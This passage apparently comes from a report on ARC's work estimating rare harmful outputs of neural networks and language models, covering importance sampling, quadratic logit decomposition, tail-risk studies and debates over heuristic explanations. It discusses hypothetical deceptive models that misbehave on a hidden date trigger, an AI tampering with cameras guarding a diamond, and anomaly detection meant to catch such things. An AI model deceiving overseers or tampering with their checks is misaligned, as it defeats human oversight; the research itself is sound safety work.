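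ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do in the 432-parameter network. After the network reads 3, 5 and 1, for example, one neuron holds about 4, the largest number so far minus the latest. Another does the same calculation without the 5 and holds about 2. Leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest, 3. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

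But the handmade network does not explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. It also has not calculated how the small errors in its descriptions add up, so it cannot use those descriptions to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider a method that matched sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. The method would have to match sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

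Cumulant propagation succeeds on wide random networks, but it does not extend easily to other kinds of network. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their weights are random, because reusing the same weights makes interesting structure more likely.

### Training only the second layer

ARC's partial result on networks with one very wide hidden layer covers only training in which the first layer keeps its random weights and gradient descent adjusts the second. However, the estimator would have to match sampling for every possible second layer.

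The advice consists of tables of polynomial coefficients, which fit within the permitted length as long as there are fewer samples to match than hidden neurons. The method was still incomplete in 2025, and ARC did not know whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice. ARC left the training of both layers for later work.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC has also tested estimates on language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random text from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

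The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common. Suppose a model produces the target token only when the input begins with a certain word, which happens once in 100,000 inputs. A tester could use that word in half of the inputs and count each success as 1/50,000 of a success, which gives the right average. In practice, the tester does not know which inputs produce the token. One method adjusts the probabilities of tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can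 also find combinations of tokens that work together.

The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it calculates a score for each token. The method records these activations for about 65,000 inputs and splits each set of 512 into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets, and finds the fraction that would produce the target token. A sorting trick avoids checking each combination. If both parts contribute equally to the output, an event with a probability of one in 100 million needs only around 10,000 samples. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be related.

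The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
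| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 44% lower than this baseline, and quadratic logit decomposition's was only 18% lower. More samples improved quadratic logit decomposition, but its performance levelled off below importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton therefore attribute its weaker performance to the assumption of independence.

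Quadratic logit decomposition is a weak test of ARC's broader approach, because it learns from samples and analyzes only the last layer. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) accepted that methods that search for inputs performed better, but argued that they could fail on a hidden trigger. The trigger might be a date, as in Xu's example, and a tester might be unable to fake documents from 2032 convincingly enough to make the model misbehave.

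With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomise details such as the president's name. The estimator might find three neurons that each detect a different detail, and calculate that harm would follow if all three were active at once. The tester wouldn't have to find an input that activates them all. No existing method can do this in a language model.

### Later methods and larger models

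The ranking of methods depends partly on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not normally know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no successful inputs for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero.

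They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it can treat an event with a probability of one in 100 million as eight steps, each with a probability of one in 10. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and searches for similar ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

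These results suggest that searching over activations can work better than searching over text, but the search may find activations that no real text produces. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of about 48%.

Other researchers have studied larger models, but with a different source of randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each question fixed and estimated how often a model's randomly sampled answers would be harmful. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

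Angell and colleagues then altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in general use.

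In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once and periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers whose internal activations suggest the rare event is more likely. This avoids building an altered model. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on both small and modern large models.

Both methods make rare harmful answers easier to measure in models that people use. But they still have to generate examples of the harm, so they would not find behaviour that depends on a trigger that the question doesn't contain.

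### Facts about the world

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. His greatest concern was empirical regularities, patterns that a model learns from data about the world. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man with that name became president. No deduction from the weights can establish this fact, so an explanation of the model has to take it as given.

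A method for explaining trained models needs a rule for which facts an explanation may take as given. "The model behaves well when asked to" is a regularity in the training data. If an explanation could assume this, it would fit an honest model and a deceptive one equally well.

ARC's idea at the time was to score explanations by how much important behaviour they accounted for, and to search for a high-scoring one using a fixed amount of computation. Matolcsi doubted that any score would direct the search to the right facts. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But the search could use all its computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and miss the facts that reveal deception.

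Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar problem. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI system that hires people or builds other systems will need steps like this. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its owners check on the diamond through cameras. "The system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

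Matolcsi gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success. He wrote that people at ARC usually gave it 10% to 20%.

### ARC's replies

Hilton replied that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful if it worked on neural networks, even if ARC's plans for it changed. Matolcsi answered that getting it to work on neural networks would also require a solution to empirical regularities. Hilton later agreed that Matolcsi was basically right about realistic uses, since any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data.

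The only exception Hilton found was estimating the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs, and he didn't find it compelling. A generative model could provide such inputs, but it would have learned from real data too, so the same facts would need explaining in that model. He still expected the problem to become much more concrete once ARC had a kind of explanation that worked for purely mathematical cases.

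In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that it now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. ARC had once expected to take some logical facts as given, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Under the new aim, an estimator for a chess-playing network should calculate how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of beating a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would.

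Only facts about inputs from the outside world would then be taken as given, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that fit. A fact such as "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not choose it.

This gives a clearer rule than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it makes the first stage harder. ARC cannot fully explain the AlgZoo network with 432 parameters, even though the AlgZoo networks are purely computational and contain no facts about the world. The researcher acknowledged that the change made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps.

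ARC's Mike Winer makes the same distinction in a 2026 account of the research, allowing sampling to learn facts about nature but not facts about the model. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the mean is actually 0, and a model does something harmful whenever its input is above 3. The true probability of harm is 0.135%. Someone who runs the model on 1,000 inputs should expect to see one or two harmful cases, and their estimate of the probability will typically be off by about 86%. If they instead use the same inputs to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability from the model's rule, the typical error is about 10%.

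The improvement depends on the inputs following a bell curve. If extreme inputs were more common, the calculation would underestimate the harm, and the 1,000 inputs might contain too few extreme ones to show it. Winer also makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately tampers with the data.

### What ARC has not yet developed

ARC has no good way to encode the structure that training creates. Its best guess is some form of compression. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without any training data. A short program could reproduce its weights exactly from the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But running it would repeat the training, so it would not give quick answers. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls many of these ideas half-baked,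 and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag".

ARC has also spent very little time on real input data. Language models receive human-written text, which does not follow a known formula like a bell curve, so an estimator would need assumptions about the text's distribution. Winer thinks that in recent months this has gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of manageable technical questions, but ARC has not yet worked on them.

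Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed part of this work. It aims to detect when an output looks good for a different reason than it did in training. If the cameras showed a diamond in training because the diamond was there, a detector should raise an alarm if they later show one because someone has altered the video. Xu's proposed alarm for a changed date check is another example. Winer writes that he cannot begin to explain how such a detector would work, and that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models perform well in training.

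Even a working detector might raise too many false alarms. Hilton named this among the objections that worried him most, along with the risk that a very small probability of catastrophe would be too small to distinguish from an estimator's ordinary error.
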